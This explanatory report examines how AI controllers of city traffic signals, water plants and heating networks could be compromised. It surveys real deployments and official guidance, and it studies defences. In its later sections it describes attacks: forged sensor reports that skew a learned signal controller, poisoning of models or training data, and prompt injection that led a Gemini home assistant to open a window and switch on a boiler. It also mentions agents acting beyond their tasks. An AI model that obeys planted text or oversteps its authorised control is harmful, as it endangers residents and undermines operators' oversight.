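# Sabotage of city infrastructure by a compromised AI controller: traffic signals, water and steam

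## How cities control traffic, water and steam, and where AI fits

A compromised AI controller is an AI system that helps run physical equipment but no longer serves the equipment's operators. In a city, the equipment could be traffic signals, the pumps and gates that move water and sewage, or the mains that carry steam or hot water to buildings. Sabotage through such a controller could jam roads, stop a pumping station or let a heating main go cold in winter. An attacker might be responsible, but a faulty sensor or a careless setting can also produce a wrong command, and a pump responds the same way whatever the cause.

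Road authorities and utilities have gradually replaced or supplemented their mechanical controls with computers. Computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OT systems were once isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but links to office networks and remote access have since removed much of that isolation. AI is a more recent addition. What a compromised AI could do to a city depends largely on where it sits in the control system and which instructions the equipment below it will accept.

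### From the sensor to the office

The basic unit of control is a loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares it with a target value, called the setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a switch) moves the process towards that target. At a pumping station or boiler house, the controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment on site. Operators in a control room use supervisory control software, known as SCADA, to monitor and command the PLCs at many sites. NIST describes a control centre that polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints when needed. Between those messages, each field device runs its own loop.

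Engineers usually draw this arrangement as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the office systems at the top. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies list established and potential uses of AI by level.

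| Purdue level | City examples | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Vehicle detectors, signal lamps, pressure gauges, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Roadside signal controller, PLC at a pumping station | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator displays for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
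| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings, plant-wide planning | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, planning, management | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported OT data |

Readings travel up this stack and commands travel down. An AI tool on the business network that receives only exported data cannot move a valve, so it can do physical harm only if someone acts on a wrong answer. Most of the uses in CISA's list are limited to monitoring and advice, even at the lower levels. Several cities and utilities already use AI for more than monitoring and advice.

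### Three commands on their way down

When an engineer in a traffic management centre gives a main road five more seconds of green, the central software sends the new timing to the signal controller, a computer in a cabinet beside the junction that times the phases and switches the lamps. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* places the roadside controller outside the central system, although a processor for adaptive timing may sit in a roadside cabinet. The controller can work in step with its neighbours or time its own junction independently, which the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* calls isolated mode. A junction can therefore keep changing its lights without the centre. The centre also cannot always reach every signal remotely. According to the Massachusetts Municipal Association, Boston's staff can adjust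 600 signals from City Hall, but about a third of the city's signals lack that capability.

A command to a water pump takes a similar route. The control room sends an instruction or a new setpoint to a remote terminal unit, a field computer that does much the same job as a PLC. In the University of Kentucky's description of a pumping station, this unit normally controls the pumps automatically, sends the start and stop signals, and reports the flow, the discharge pressure, whether each pump is running and whether it is under remote or local control. Further along the pipe, there may be a pressure-reducing valve that needs no computer. A spring holds the downstream pressure, and a worker changes the setpoint by turning a screw. A command from the control room, including a false one, can change that setpoint only if the utility has fitted a motor to the adjustment.

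In district heating, a central plant sends hot water through a city's pipes, and operators most want to get the supply temperature right. For a steam main, it would be the pressure. The supervisory system passes a single target, which affects every building on the main, to local controllers at the plant. These adjust valves, pumps and burners until the sensor readings match the target.

Each of these routes may include an interlock, a device or fixed rule that blocks a dangerous state whatever command arrives. One example is a switch that cuts a pump's power when its intake runs dry. Many limits in control software don't qualify, because they are settings that someone with enough access can change. Boston requires at least 20 seconds of crossing time on a 45-foot crosswalk, a policy that engineers apply when they review a timing plan. It becomes an interlock only if the equipment at the junction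 rejects anything shorter and the central software cannot override that limit.

### Four degrees of authority

An AI system can send commands through these routes only if its operator has authorised it to. Its authority can be divided into four levels: analysing data, recommending changes for a person to make, changing setpoints within limits, and rewriting control logic (the program that a PLC or signal controller runs).

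Traffic agencies commonly use AI only for analysis. In June 2026 Washington's District Department of Transportation announced a monitoring platform for more than 1,600 signals. Its engineers use the measurements and do the retiming themselves (DDOT 2026). Similar software from the same supplier, Flow Labs, monitors 2,500 signals for North Carolina, but the state does not use it for real-time control, according to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*. In Helsinki the energy company Helen has a computer model of its 1,400-kilometre heating network. The supplier, Gradyent, reports that the model has run in real time since March 2024, estimating temperatures and flows to support operators' decisions.

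Boston is the best-described case of AI that only recommends changes. Google's Project Green Light infers signal timings from the movement of phones and proposes small adjustments. According to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light*, the city's Traffic Management Center reviews these proposals and engineers make the changes. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly the city's Chief of Streets, says in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the software has no direct connection to the signal control system. A bad recommendation therefore takes effect only if someone who knows the junction accepts it. The software sometimes misreads the sequence of phases at complicated junctions, which a human reviewer can catch. Boston has applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised intersections and reversed the changes at about a third of those locations,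 because they brought no improvement or made things worse. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Google's advice, in many cases because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or steer commuters elsewhere.

When AI changes signal timings itself, that person is absent, or at least further from the decision. Nine signals on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, switched to adaptive control in early May 2026, after months of field testing and calibration described in *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) by Caltrans, the state transport department, which runs the road. The Transportation Agency for Monterey County's *TAMC Board Highlights* (2026) explains that the system incorporates AI and continuously adjusts the signals to traffic, in a pilot due to last five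 years. In San José, AI gives buses green-light priority on all 24 of the city's routes, Route Fifty's *California city taps AI to improve public bus service and increase ridership* (2026) reports. In Arlington, Texas, software calculates how many vehicles and pedestrians are passing through the entertainment district and adjusts the signals automatically, according to Roads & Bridges' *How Cities Are Using AI and Smart Tech to Improve Traffic*.

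The term "AI" is used loosely in this field. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) describes signals that change their patterns in real time, but uses only the term "smart tech". For sabotage, the label matters less than what the software is allowed to control.

Water treatment has gone furthest in using AI for control. K-water, South Korea's national water company, runs a plant at Hwaseong in which AI covers eight treatment processes. According to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation for the company (Shin, 2025), the models analyse live measurements every one to five minutes and then control valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the right dose by regression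 and injects it. The models use random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other long-established statistical techniques, and are trained on one to three years of plant data. An attacker could feed them false readings, but could not manipulate them with written instructions as one might a chatbot.

K-water's web page *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists turning pumps on and off among the AI's actions, which is a direct command rather than a change of setpoint. However, the same page describes the separate energy-management system as one that "suggests" operation plans, so it is not clear who makes the final decision for every pump. Outside visitors give similar accounts of the AI's role. AWWA, the American Water Works Association, reports from a tour that AI runs the inlet valves, dosing and filtration, and a Tokyo Metropolitan Government document notes that human involvement in the dosing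 rates is minimal. Shin counts 43 plants in the national programme, a figure based on the company's own account. Another Korean operator, Daejeon's city waterworks, announced an AI system that determines and controls the coagulant dose at its Wolpyeong plant, with full operation from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. All these systems work inside treatment plants, so they are not evidence that AI commands the pumps and valves under a city's streets.

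The clearest example in heating is Copenhagen, where the utility HOFOR ran a pilot from 2020 and then chose AI software as its standard tool for optimising the supply temperature of its district heating. In Industrial News' *HOFOR partners with Danfoss to optimise Danish district heating network*, HOFOR manager Kim Kanstrup presents this as more precise control that customers would not notice. The supplier, Danfoss, writes of "automatically optimizing" the temperature from weather forecasts, live measurements and predicted demand, but does not specify whether an operator approves each new value. Helsinki may follow, since Gradyent has announced that its model will supply live temperature setpoints to Helen's main plants. Operators control both heating systems by temperature, so these examples apply only loosely to steam.

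The limits on the software are the important part of this third degree, and the part the public knows least about. Neither Shin nor the Monterey agency reports how far the software may change a dose or a green time. A compromised AI could be little more than a nuisance if that range is narrow, but with a wide range, safety would depend on whatever interlocks the operator has installed.

None of the cities and utilities above reports letting AI rewrite control logic, though CISA expects vendors to offer "intelligent devices" that use AI for engineering and modifying control. An AI with that power could change how a controller responds to every later command, including the rules by which it rejects bad ones. The cities' and utilities' announced plans mostly extend what Hwaseong already does. The City of Busan aims to complete autonomous operation of its water treatment in 2029. K-water and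 OpenAI announced in October 2025 that they would develop frameworks for autonomous plant operations, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). This could bring language models closer to plant control, but how much authority they would have is still unclear. In Virginia, the City of Alexandria's *Intelligent Safety Systems* mentions AI only as a possibility for the second phase of its adaptive signals, due in 2029.

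It is hard to judge how typical the automatic cases are, because there is no census of them. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and most of his examples come from energy, manufacturing and mining. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish outlet ETN that he knew of no operational technology (OT) environment in Finland where AI changes the network's operation without human approval. He was speaking of industrial data networks, not of pumps or boilers, so both accounts can be right. The named deployments show that some operators let AI act on equipment, but not that most do.

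### One AI or many

A single AI controlling a city's signals, water and heat would be an extreme case, because these services usually have different owners, control rooms and networks. Boston's transportation department manages the city's signals, a state agency runs those on Highway 68, and a national company operates the plant at Hwaseong. None of the deployments described above covers both traffic and water. An attacker who gained control of one would not automatically control the others.

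Control could still become concentrated, most visibly through shared suppliers. Arlington and Dallas have installed the same company's traffic system, and the City of Boston counted 17 cities in Project Green Light. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* reports that one contractor, BizData, led the work on autonomous dosing at the plant and was also heavily involved in pump scheduling. The danger depends on how much authority the software has. A corrupted update to Green Light would give many cities bad recommendations, which engineers could reject. The same fault in software that adjusts signals automatically could change the signals before anyone had reviewed it.

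The company behind the Highway 68 system now also sells a tool that answers engineers' questions in ordinary language and another that generates timing plans, according to ERTICO's *Miovision launches AI-powered traffic optimisation solution*. A city that buys all three depends on one firm to diagnose traffic problems, plan signal timing and control the signals in real time.

Two utilities with different suppliers and no link between their networks may still rely on the same cloud platform. CISA points out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that some operators run SCADA in the cloud.

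Common ownership of several services can concentrate control more directly. HOFOR supplies water, heating, gas and cooling and manages wastewater for more than a million people in Greater Copenhagen. Danfoss describes its software there as acting only on heating, but such a utility could extend one AI across several services without negotiating with other organisations. A city-wide operations centre, which brings information from several departments into one room or onto one platform, could also concentrate control. A compromised AI in a centre that only receives data can mislead people, and if the centre can also issue commands, the separation between departments offers little protection.

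### Five forms of compromise

NIST lists unauthorised commands, false information sent to operators and altered software among the incidents that operational technology (OT) may face, with or without AI. Each of these can also happen through an AI controller, and the AI itself may go beyond its orders. Compromise can take five forms.

- Hijacking: an outsider takes over the AI's instructions or access and issues commands through it, for example by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction.
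- False data: the AI works as its designers intended, but its inputs no longer describe the real street, pipe or boiler.
- Tampering: someone alters the model, its software or its training data, so that it gives wrong outputs even when its inputs are sound.
- Misconfiguration: the operator or supplier gives the AI a wrong goal, limit or connection by mistake.
- Out-of-scope action: the AI takes a step that its operator never authorised, although no outsider has directed it to.

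## The main views on giving AI control

Only some of these five forms of compromise need an attacker, and people who worry about different forms give cities different advice on how much authority an AI should have. A group of national security agencies wants AI to advise and people to decide. Some road authorities already let AI adjust signals by itself, within limits. Other people think the urgent problem is poorly protected equipment, whether or not an AI is connected to it. Still others see the AI as a hazard even when nobody is attacking.

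### AI advises, people decide

CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote the December 2025 guidance with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their central concern is that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, sometimes makes up a plausible answer, and an operator who trusts it could damage equipment or create an unsafe condition. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

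The agencies are less absolute about AI in general. They say operators should limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. One reason is that trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Another is that some AI systems are too slow for equipment that has to react at once. The agencies also expect that staff who keep making decisions will stay in practice for emergencies.

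The guidance has four principles. The first is to understand AI, which includes learning how it fails and training staff to check its output by other means, such as a separate sensor or direct observation. The second is to consider whether to use AI in the plant at all, since an established tool may do the job. An operator who still wants AI should find out how the vendor will use the plant's data and keep the ability to turn AI features off. The plant should also send data out to the AI rather than give the AI a standing connection into the plant.

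The third principle is governance and assurance. Operators should settle who is responsible for what, test the AI away from live equipment and choose a threshold at which the plant returns to conventional control. The fourth principle is oversight and failsafe practice, and the agencies state that humans are responsible for functional safety. Operators should log the AI's actions under its own identity, set safe operating bounds and include AI failure in their emergency plans.

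The document's guidance is voluntary. It leaves room for automatic AI, since the agencies' list of uses includes small models in local controllers. Where an AI already updates control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds and independent sensor readings to bring a person back into the process. Two gaps they point out help explain their caution. International technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, and AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

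Google's Project Green Light shows what a city can gain from an AI that only gives advice. The City of Boston reports up to 33% fewer unnecessary stops at certain congested intersections that it retimed on the software's advice. Google says in *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) that an engineer can apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes. Vancouver has kept the AI even more separate from its signal system. Under its agreement, described in Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, the city gives Google no signal timing plans and can leave with 60 days' notice.

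A city that has engineers review each change to its traffic signals gives up speed. The engineers can improve the timing plan for a typical Tuesday, but they can't respond to every queue as it forms.

### Automatic control inside fixed limits

The first argument for automatic control is that it could shorten those queues. Bangkok's city administration complains that its fixed-time signals show green to empty roads and that staff have to travel to the junction to adjust them, according to The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic*. Its newer system uses cameras to monitor traffic and adjusts the length of each green light in real time. People could not practically approve every adjustment, so if AI is to make them, safety has to come from limiting what it can change.

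San José's bus priority system has a limit of this kind. It can hold a green light a little longer or shorten a red one, whereas the system for ambulances and fire engines can change the signal immediately. Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster* describes the bus system's influence as a nudge. If that limit holds, someone who hijacked the bus system could make only these small changes to signal timing.

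Beijing's Haidian district uses AI traffic signals at 19 junctions, where the software adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when traffic is heavy, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Few operators publish such a range. The newspaper does not say whether the equipment at the junction would block an extension longer than 15 seconds.

In Tees Valley, in north-east England, software predicts congestion from a virtual copy of the road network and adjusts the traffic signals. It covers 196 sets of signals, according to tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*, which relays a BBC report. In that article, the regional mayor, Ben Houchen, calls the results concrete and measurable. Inc. Russia adds that the software makes the adjustments without an operator. Israel's national transport infrastructure company, Netivei Israel, has about 170 AI-based adaptive signals. Eitan Silberstein,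 who heads its traffic technologies unit, hopes to make all 750 of the company's junctions adaptive within five years, according to Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*.

| Place | Reported gain | Who supplied the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidian, Beijing (13 junctions) | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Not stated by Beijing Daily | The period before the AI went live |
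| Israel (25 junctions) | 25 seconds per vehicle on average | Netivei Israel, in Globes | Not stated |
| Tees Valley (6 junctions) | About 5,000 hours of waiting in a year, delays down by up to 50% | The regional authority, in tportal | Not stated |
| Bangkok (74 junctions) | Travel time down about 10% to 41% | The city administration, in The Thaiger | Not stated |
| San José (bus routes) | 20% faster | The city, in Fast Company | Not stated |

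Most of these figures come from the organisation that runs the system, and none from a named independent evaluator. They are also hard to compare. Netivei Israel estimates that drivers at one junction, Furedeis, save 771 hours a day. The largest saving in Tees Valley, at the A174 Parkway, was 2,780 hours in a year, or less than eight hours a day. Furedeis is busy, with some 80,000 vehicles a day, but a hundredfold difference suggests that the two authorities are not measuring the same thing. Silberstein also points out that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next.

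The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a controller trained by trial and reward in simulation cut average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timing, and by 34.4% compared with ordinary signals that respond to waiting vehicles. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more demanding baseline, the coordinated timing plans that engineers had installed on a real corridor. Its learned controller improved westbound travel time by 24%, again in simulation.

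Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, tested the baseline problem directly with 240 simulation runs on a street network from central Tel Aviv. The responsive signals were simple and rule-based. Aharoni measured how long each trip took, including any wait to enter the network. Judging from the published averages, the best responsive signals beat the original fixed plan by about 72% in the heaviest traffic. When Aharoni shortened the fixed plan's total green time from 60 seconds to 40, the advantage fell to 18.3%.

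The simulation is rough. Aharoni did not calibrate it against local traffic, and its vehicles lose almost no time moving off at a green light, which favors signals that change often. But if real streets behave at all similarly, a city could get much of the benefit by retiming its fixed plans, as Boston's engineers do with Google's advice. That is a good argument for the agencies' position, but an 18% improvement on a decent plan would still be valuable on a congested network. Many places may rule out adaptive signals because of their cost. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that only around 4 to 5% of US traffic signals adapt in this way, and the magazine describes such signals as effective but costly to install and maintain.

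There is less evidence about AI control of heat and water. The best-known precedent is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that a machine-learning system's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly, under its operators' supervision. Google took the measurements itself, and experimenting is much easier in a data centre than on a network that heats people's homes.

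Studies of city networks have mostly used models. Grandits, Coss and Haase (2025), in *Optimal dynamic thermal plant control*, applied established optimisation methods to a realistic model of a Swiss district heating network. They calculated that running the network at lower temperatures would save around 8%, and that operating costs would be about 12% lower if the plant also responded to changing energy prices. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, scheduled pumps on a model of the water network in Randers, Denmark, using a method that allows for errors in the demand forecast. It kept within the system's constraints more reliably than other predictive methods did, at a comparable cost.

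Savings in real buildings are hard to measure, for much the same reason Silberstein gives for junctions. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) includes a five-day example in which advanced control of one zone appeared to save $1.83. Heat had leaked in from the zone next door, which cost $1.21 more to heat as a result, so the whole building saved only $0.62. In district-heated buildings, analysts can estimate savings by comparing the supply water temperature with what the old controls would have set in the same weather. The version of this method in *Evaluating consumption effects of intelligent control algorithms for district heated buildings* (2026) assumes that rooms stay as warm as before and that residents use as much hot water, so its estimate is wrong if the new controls leave the rooms cooler.

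In one test on working equipment, an AI controller did worse than fixed rules. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that a learned controller reached an energy efficiency of 72.1% over 90 simulated days, against 69.7% for fixed rules. On the real system, the learned controller reached 72.4% and the rules reached 74.7%. The learned controller was also worse at delivering the energy the site needed. The real test lasted only three days, so the exact gap means little, but utilities should worry that the simulation ranked the two controllers wrongly even though the researchers had calibrated it.

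### Fix the exposed equipment first

On one view, a utility that can't list the devices connected to its network, or detect an intruder on it, should spend money on fixing that before it debates how much authority to give an AI. An intruder who can already reach a pump's controller doesn't need to compromise an AI. The fixes would also help against every other kind of attacker, including any who later tried to get in through an AI.

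Lee comes close to this position. He reports that attackers are already inside industrial networks whose owners are not watching for them. A group that his company, Dragos, calls KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Another, ELECTRUM, attacked renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025. He attributes neither campaign to a compromised AI controller. He also reports that industrial organisations with thorough visibility into their operational technology networks contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry.

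Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, and an organisation that invests in it may well be better prepared in other ways, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference in that last comparison.

Lee argues that AI makes an existing weakness worse, because it adds automatic decisions to systems whose owners already struggle to work out what went wrong after an incident. He writes that pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI reduces the time for testing and the scrutiny of new vendors. He wants monitoring in place before AI spreads further, along with the same testing discipline that engineers have long applied to control systems. He does not claim that exposed equipment is a larger danger than AI.

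CISA and its partners give some support to the "repair first" case, noting that AI systems still have traditional cybersecurity risks and so still need access controls, audits and encryption. But they also warn that an AI can open new routes from the internet to the equipment. A utility that secures its network this year and connects a cloud-based AI the next may have to redo some of that security work. And since no utility ever finishes securing its network, "repair first" would mean never using AI unless it set a definite standard for the repairs.

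### A danger that needs no attacker

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, warns about accidents in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), and predicts such a shutdown by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". He argues that even developers cannot always predict how a small configuration change will affect a complex model. In Gartner's main example, a model that helps balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions.

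Gartner's forecast deserves little weight as a prediction. The announcement gives no probability, data or derivation, and refers clients to a separate report. It also doesn't specify how large or long a shutdown would have to be, so one brief failure in any G20 country might satisfy the wording. Its examples are power grids and factories, so the forecast has little bearing on a city's traffic signals or pumps.

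The mechanism is easier to defend than the date. Aharoni's experiment happens to show how much one setting can matter. When the longest permitted green light rose from 1.25 to 3 times its planned length, with everything else unchanged, the average time per trip in heavy traffic rose more than ninefold. The signals performed far worse than the fixed plan they were supposed to improve on. This is a problem for anyone who relies on fixed limits, because the faulty setting was itself a limit.

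CISA and its partners list several other ways AI can cause trouble without an attacker. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes around it. False alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns. Staff who rely on the AI can lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The agencies also expect AI to tie actions more tightly together, which raises the risk of a cascading failure, in which one system fails and brings down others that depend on it. AI researchers also worry that agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, may act outside the scope of those tasks.

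None of this shows that AI controllers fail more often than the people and simple rules they replace. Engineers misplaced decimal points long before AI, and a fixed signal plan based on old traffic counts is slightly wrong every day. The three-day industrial test compared an AI controller directly with simple rules, and the rules did better, but it covered only one controller at one site.

### Where the views fit together

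Timo Lindfors of Advania, speaking to ETN, combines two of these views, with the agencies' position applying now and automatic control later. He says experts want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what the risks are before anyone carries it out. In many critical networks a second expert checks even a human colleague's change, and Lindfors wants comparable control over AI, including a plan for undoing each change if it goes wrong. He would begin with tasks where people can contain the effects, and he expects operators to loosen the limits as the AI proves reliable.

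The agencies' advice against LLMs applies to safety decisions. Adding five seconds of green on a main road is not normally a safety decision, but cutting the time pedestrians have to cross is. An engineer could accept the advice and still let software adjust the green within a narrow range, provided that the software cannot change the minimum crossing time for pedestrians.

Everyone wants the equipment to be able to run without the AI. The agencies ask operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Lee wants a fallback partly because a vendor could go out of business overnight. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. Agreeing on an off switch is easier than making sure that the equipment still works properly after someone uses it.

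There is a real conflict over pace. Lee wants monitoring before adoption accelerates any further, while Silberstein's five-year target would mean converting more than a hundred junctions a year. Gartner recommends its override "even during full autonomy", a degree of control that the nine agencies would rather operators did not hand over. Several questions of fact lie behind these disagreements:

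- How much does automatic control add to a fixed plan that engineers keep up to date with AI advice? If the answer is a few per cent, a city has little reason to accept the extra risk.
- Can the AI, or someone who has taken it over, change the limits that are supposed to contain it?
- Do the people who approve an AI's proposals notice the bad ones, and could they run the equipment themselves if they had to?
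- Does an AI give intruders something that they could not get from the poorly protected equipment beneath it? The case for fixing that equipment first is strongest if it does not.
- How often do AI controllers go wrong with nobody attacking them, compared with the rules and people they replace?
- When one does go wrong, does the damage stay at a single junction or plant, or does it reach other services?

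## How an AI controller could be compromised

Each way of compromising an AI controller should be judged by how much risk the AI adds to that of ordinary control software. The AI adds little when an attacker steals a login, because someone with a stolen password could already misuse a city's pumps before an AI was connected to them. It adds a good deal when a language model reads text written by strangers. The strength of the evidence also varies. Researchers have tested false data and prompt injection in experiments, while concern about stolen access and tampering rests mainly on official warnings.

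### Stolen access

Utility staff and the AI's supplier need accounts that let them set the controller's targets and limits, install updates and investigate faults. Anyone who steals a login can do whatever its owner could. That may mean only reading data, but a thief with a more powerful account could widen the limits on the AI and then make it send setpoints that the old limits would have blocked.

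Ordinary SCADA software has the same weakness. An AI makes it worse mostly by adding companies and connections, such as a supplier that hosts the model or a cloud platform that runs it. CISA and its partner agencies warn that an operator may be unable to see which functions in a vendor's product connect to the outside or change standard engineering workflows. A supplier could also misuse its legitimate access. The agencies add that a foreign company may have to follow its government's directions, even against its customer's interests.

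Wrong commands may be harder to spot when they come from an AI. A colleague may question a person who raises a pump's setpoint at three in the morning, but the models at the Hwaseong water plant recalculate every one to five minutes, day and night, so one more change would look routine. This is an inference, and the agencies' table of AI risks includes no example of an intruder using an AI controller in this way.

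### False sensor data

False readings can mislead an AI controller, just as a stuck float switch can keep a pump running. But a learned controller usually takes in more data than a simple device, and some of it may come from outside the operator's own equipment, such as from vehicles or phones. Each extra source is another place where someone could introduce a false reading.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) measured the effect at a simulated junction in Cologne. DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. The controller received wireless reports about queues and waiting times, and every ten seconds it chose one of eight signal phases. The attacker could only exaggerate the traffic on one of the four approaches. Without fake reports, the average wait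 was 5.3 seconds.

| How the attacker exaggerated the traffic | Average wait with less false data | Average wait with more false data |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, using an imitation of the controller | 15.4 seconds | 27.2 seconds |
| Crudely, with no knowledge of the controller | 17.5 seconds | 28.4 seconds |
| At random | 9.8 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

The attacker gained almost nothing from expertise, since crude exaggeration did at least as much harm as calculated exaggeration. In a separate comparison, full access to the controller's internal workings made no clear difference (17.0 seconds against 16.4). Keeping a model secret is therefore poor protection if outsiders can forge its inputs. Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel, not the learned controller. A simpler signal that relied on the same reports might do just as badly, but they did not test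 one.

Nearly all the extra delay fell on the other three approaches. With the smaller amount of false data, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The wait on the approach with the exaggerated traffic fell slightly, because the controller gave it 66% of the green time instead of 46%. The attack could not produce conflicting green lights, because all eight phases were safe combinations and the simulation inserted three seconds of yellow at every change.

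Even with the worst false data in the table, the junction did better than under a fixed-time plan, which ignores such reports and produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds. That comparison may be misleading, because Aharoni's simulations of Tel Aviv showed that a badly timed fixed plan can easily make the alternative look better than it is.

The study is a preprint about one junction, and it leaves defences, such as checking whether a report is plausible, to later work. The attack also worked on five versions of the controller that the researchers had trained separately, so the result was not limited to one of them. It is less clear what would happen in a real city. Bangkok's signals use cameras and Google's Green Light uses the movement of phones, and either kind of data might be easier or harder to fake than vehicle reports.

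People might also send false data for reasons other than sabotage. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) tested a scheme in which a group of vehicles sends false data to the signals to shorten its own journeys. The vehicles saved significant time, although the effect shrank as more of them joined.

### Tampering with the model or its training data

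An attacker could tamper with the AI model by altering the finished model, altering an update on its way from the supplier, or corrupting the data the model learns from (known as data poisoning). A tampered model goes on making bad decisions, whereas false readings mislead the AI only until someone corrects them.

The biggest difference between an AI controller and an ordinary control program is that poisoning is harder to detect in the AI. An engineer can compare the program in a PLC with an approved copy and read the lines that have changed. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Comparing files would still reveal that someone had replaced the model after its approval. But if the attacker corrupted the training data beforehand, the comparison would show no change, because the approved copy is already poisoned.

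Testing might not reveal the problem either. CISA and its partners say that training data often lacks rare, safety-related situations, and a utility with few records of such situations will also struggle to test for them. The agencies add that errors are harder to diagnose because a model's decisions are difficult to explain. They also mention that poisoning can be inadvertent. A plant could poison its own model by training it on months of readings from a faulty gauge.

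Deliberate poisoning would be harder with some models than others. Hwaseong's models learn from one to three years of plant data, so an attacker would probably have to alter much of that data to change what they learn. A corrupted update would be quicker and could reach every customer of the same supplier. The agencies list manipulated data, models and deployment software as possible ways to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures, but as with stolen access, they cite no incident.

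### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works only on an AI that follows written instructions. A language-model agent receives its instructions as text, and the emails, reports and web pages it reads are also text. The model has no firm boundary between the two. Conventional software can also treat data as a command, but programmers can usually find and fix the flaw. Developers of language-model agents have to rely instead on filters, restricted permissions and requests for confirmation.

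The best-known physical demonstration took place in a home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested assistants built on Google's Gemini that could read a user's calendar and email and operate devices in the user's apartment. They planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user later asked an everyday question about that material, the assistant read the planted text and acted on it. In two of the 14 scenarios, the assistant opened a window and switched on a boiler. In others, it deleted calendar events and streamed video of the user. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

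Researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a method adapted from a car-industry standard. The ratings combine likelihood with impact, both of which the researchers judged themselves. Attacks that needed little equipment, expertise or preparation scored higher for likelihood. The researchers rated the safety impact of switching on a home boiler as moderate, and that of opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in.

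Nassi and colleagues told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, better detection of planted instructions and stricter handling of links. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google calls the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

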